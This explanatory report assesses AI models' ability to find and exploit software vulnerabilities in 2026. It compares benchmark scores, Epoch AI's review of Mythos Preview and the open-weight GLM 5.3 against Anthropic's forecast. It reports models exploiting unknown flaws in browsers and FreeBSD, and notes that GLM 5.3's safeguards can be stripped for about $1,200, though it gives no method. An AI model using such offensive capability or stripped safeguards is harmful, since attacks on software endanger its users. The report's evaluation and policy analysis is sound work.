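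In September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit new flaws in many well-defended systems, which is close to the wording of the Critical level. Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench could not have shown that it can find such flaws. The two unreported V8 vulnerabilities it found while working on patched ones are more direct evidence.

Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework lists, among the outcomes Meta aims to prevent, automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. This threshold depends partly on how fast defenders work, which no test of the model alone can measure. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers whether a model would help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm, but it sets no threshold for zero-days. Anthropic tested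 its models for cyber ability in 2025, but its Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for it.

Meta and Google have published scores of 0 per cent, listed by Epoch AI, for Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro on CyScenarioBench, in which models must complete whole simulated attacks. A zero on such a long task is reasonable evidence that a model could not run an attack unaided at the time, but the model may have failed at any of several steps, only some of which involve exploits. Such results also become outdated quickly. By June 2026, Opus 4.8 completed 16.6 per cent of its runs on the same benchmark, Mythos Preview 29.2 per cent and Mythos 5 36.7 per cent.

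### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

Enough time has passed to compare predictions and judgements from the first half of 2026 with later results. In June, Epoch AI examined the public evidence on whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, and reached different conclusions about exploiting bugs and finding them.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90 per cent interval 3 to 13), meaning that a model on the trend would have reached its level about seven months later. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5), so the two intervals overlap. Some sceptics had argued the two models were about equal. Epoch AI found that part of the disagreement came from tests on an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.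 Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version in April.

The evidence on finding bugs was less clear. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so more searching with older models might have produced much of the spring's rise in reported vulnerabilities. Epoch AI concluded from this, the modest result on curl, and AISLE's work with small models that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview's advantage in finding bugs seemed to be mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which bugs were serious.

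People who had used the model gave similar accounts. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), an unnamed person said that Mythos Preview could find more from a weaker prompt, while existing models needed longer and more complicated instructions. Anthony Grieco, the chief security officer of the networking company Cisco, mentioned that the model was fast and helped reduce false positives. These accounts support the sceptics' view that the model did not revolutionise bug finding, but they have little bearing on exploits, where the model improved most.

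Later results fit Epoch AI's distinction. The three models in Anthropic's September search test caused crashes about equally often but differed widely in how often they took control of the program. Anthropic designed and ran that test, and a crash only roughly indicates that a model has found a useful bug.

If Epoch AI is right, success on patched bugs was better evidence of zero-day ability in 2026 than it had been before. In its view, searching for flaws was not the main limit on earlier models, so a large improvement on patched bugs should have carried over to zero-days fairly directly. Mythos Preview's exploits for previously unknown flaws in FreeBSD and every major browser suggest that it did. Success on patched bugs would have been much weaker evidence for GPT-4 in 2024, which could exploit most of 15 web flaws with a description but found only five without one.

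### Anthropic's forecast and GLM 5.3

On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become "widely available in the next 6-12 months", or between late November 2026 and late May 2027. They also expected exploit development to require far less expertise as a result.

In June, Z.ai's chief executive told Elon Musk that the company's GLM series would reach the class of Mythos before the first quarter of 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*). This forecast was partly a statement of intent, since the chief executive could influence the result. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports a less specific warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that open models could soon have abilities like those of Mythos.

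Open models were some way behind the frontier at the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The next strong open model, Kimi K3, scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, better than GLM-5.2 but well below Mythos Preview's 69 per cent.

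*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released GLM 5.3's weights in late August under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them. On 17 September, CAISI ranked GLM 5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

CAISI's ranking compares GLM 5.3 only with other open models, so it could be true even if GLM 5.3 were far behind Mythos Preview. Anthropic compared GLM 5.3 directly with its own restricted model. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it sells a competing product and was arguing that open models lacked proper safeguards. But Z.ai's own figures also put GLM 5.3 fairly close to Anthropic's models.

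| Test | GLM 5.3 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, attempts that ended in a full exploit | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 | |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 54.4% | 69% | 78.0% |
| Timed exploit test, two hours | 105 | 157 | 181 |
| Timed exploit test, six hours | 130 | 204 | 247 |
| Anthropic's search test, control of the program | 4% | 6% | |
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83% | |

Some rows combine results from different testers. The Mythos Preview figures for the timed test come from ExploitGym, which is probably the same test that Z.ai reported, since the time limits match. Differences in set-up could easily account for a few points of difference in any row.

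In the tests that require an exploit, GLM 5.3 succeeded between about two-thirds and nine-tenths as often as Mythos Preview. The difference between 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts could be chance. The CyberGym result, which Axios reported when Z.ai announced the model, is the least informative, because strong models now score close to the maximum on that test and it requires only a crash, not an exploit. The search test is the most relevant to zero-days because it gives no hint about any flaw. Vonk (2026) notes in *Open weights, no brakes* that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero on it, and that Anthropic regards GLM 5.3's 4 per cent as crossing a threshold. The exact rate is uncertain because the test has only 100 tasks, but GLM 5.3 can clearly do something that its predecessor could not.

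Japan's AI Safety Institute found a similarly large improvement. It judged GLM 5.3 to be more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

If GLM 5.3 counts as a model at the level of Mythos Preview, it arrived sooner than Anthropic forecast. It came about three months after the prediction, half the minimum that Cheng and colleagues had expected. Adding AISI's lag to Mythos Preview's April release would have correctly predicted a date between August and November. AISI warned against this calculation because its figures could not show whether open models would repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. The longer lag of 2025 would have given October 2026 to February 2027, much closer to Anthropic's window.

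The forecast had also arguably not come true by September. Barry estimates that GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind proprietary models on a broad index of hacking ability. GLM 5.3 was released in August, so that puts it roughly where proprietary models were in February, before Mythos Preview existed. Irregular likewise found that GLM 5.3 still trailed the leading models. The forecast does not specify which tests a model must match, so it is defensible to say either that it had come true or that it had not. GLM 5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level at building exploits for known V8 bugs, but the evidence that it had done so on longer attacks is weaker.

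"Widely available" also needs a definition. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, and Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as a version of that model without the cybersecurity safeguards. So the underlying ability was on general sale within weeks of the forecast, though with safeguards meant to stop customers from using it for attacks. Users of GLM 5.3 can remove its safeguards for about $1,200, according to Vonk.

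The prediction about expertise is harder to score. In Anthropic's test of GLM 5.3 on a popular browser, the researcher spent less than an hour of their own time on an attack that used several unknown flaws, but they were a professional who knew what to ask for and could recognise a real result. A fair test would give the same model and target to people with no security training and compare their success rate with that of professionals.

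Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM 5.3 by early October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is relevant to policy but is poor evidence about the model's abilities. Later that month, Epoch AI's researchers reported using the same model to break into six versions of Firefox.
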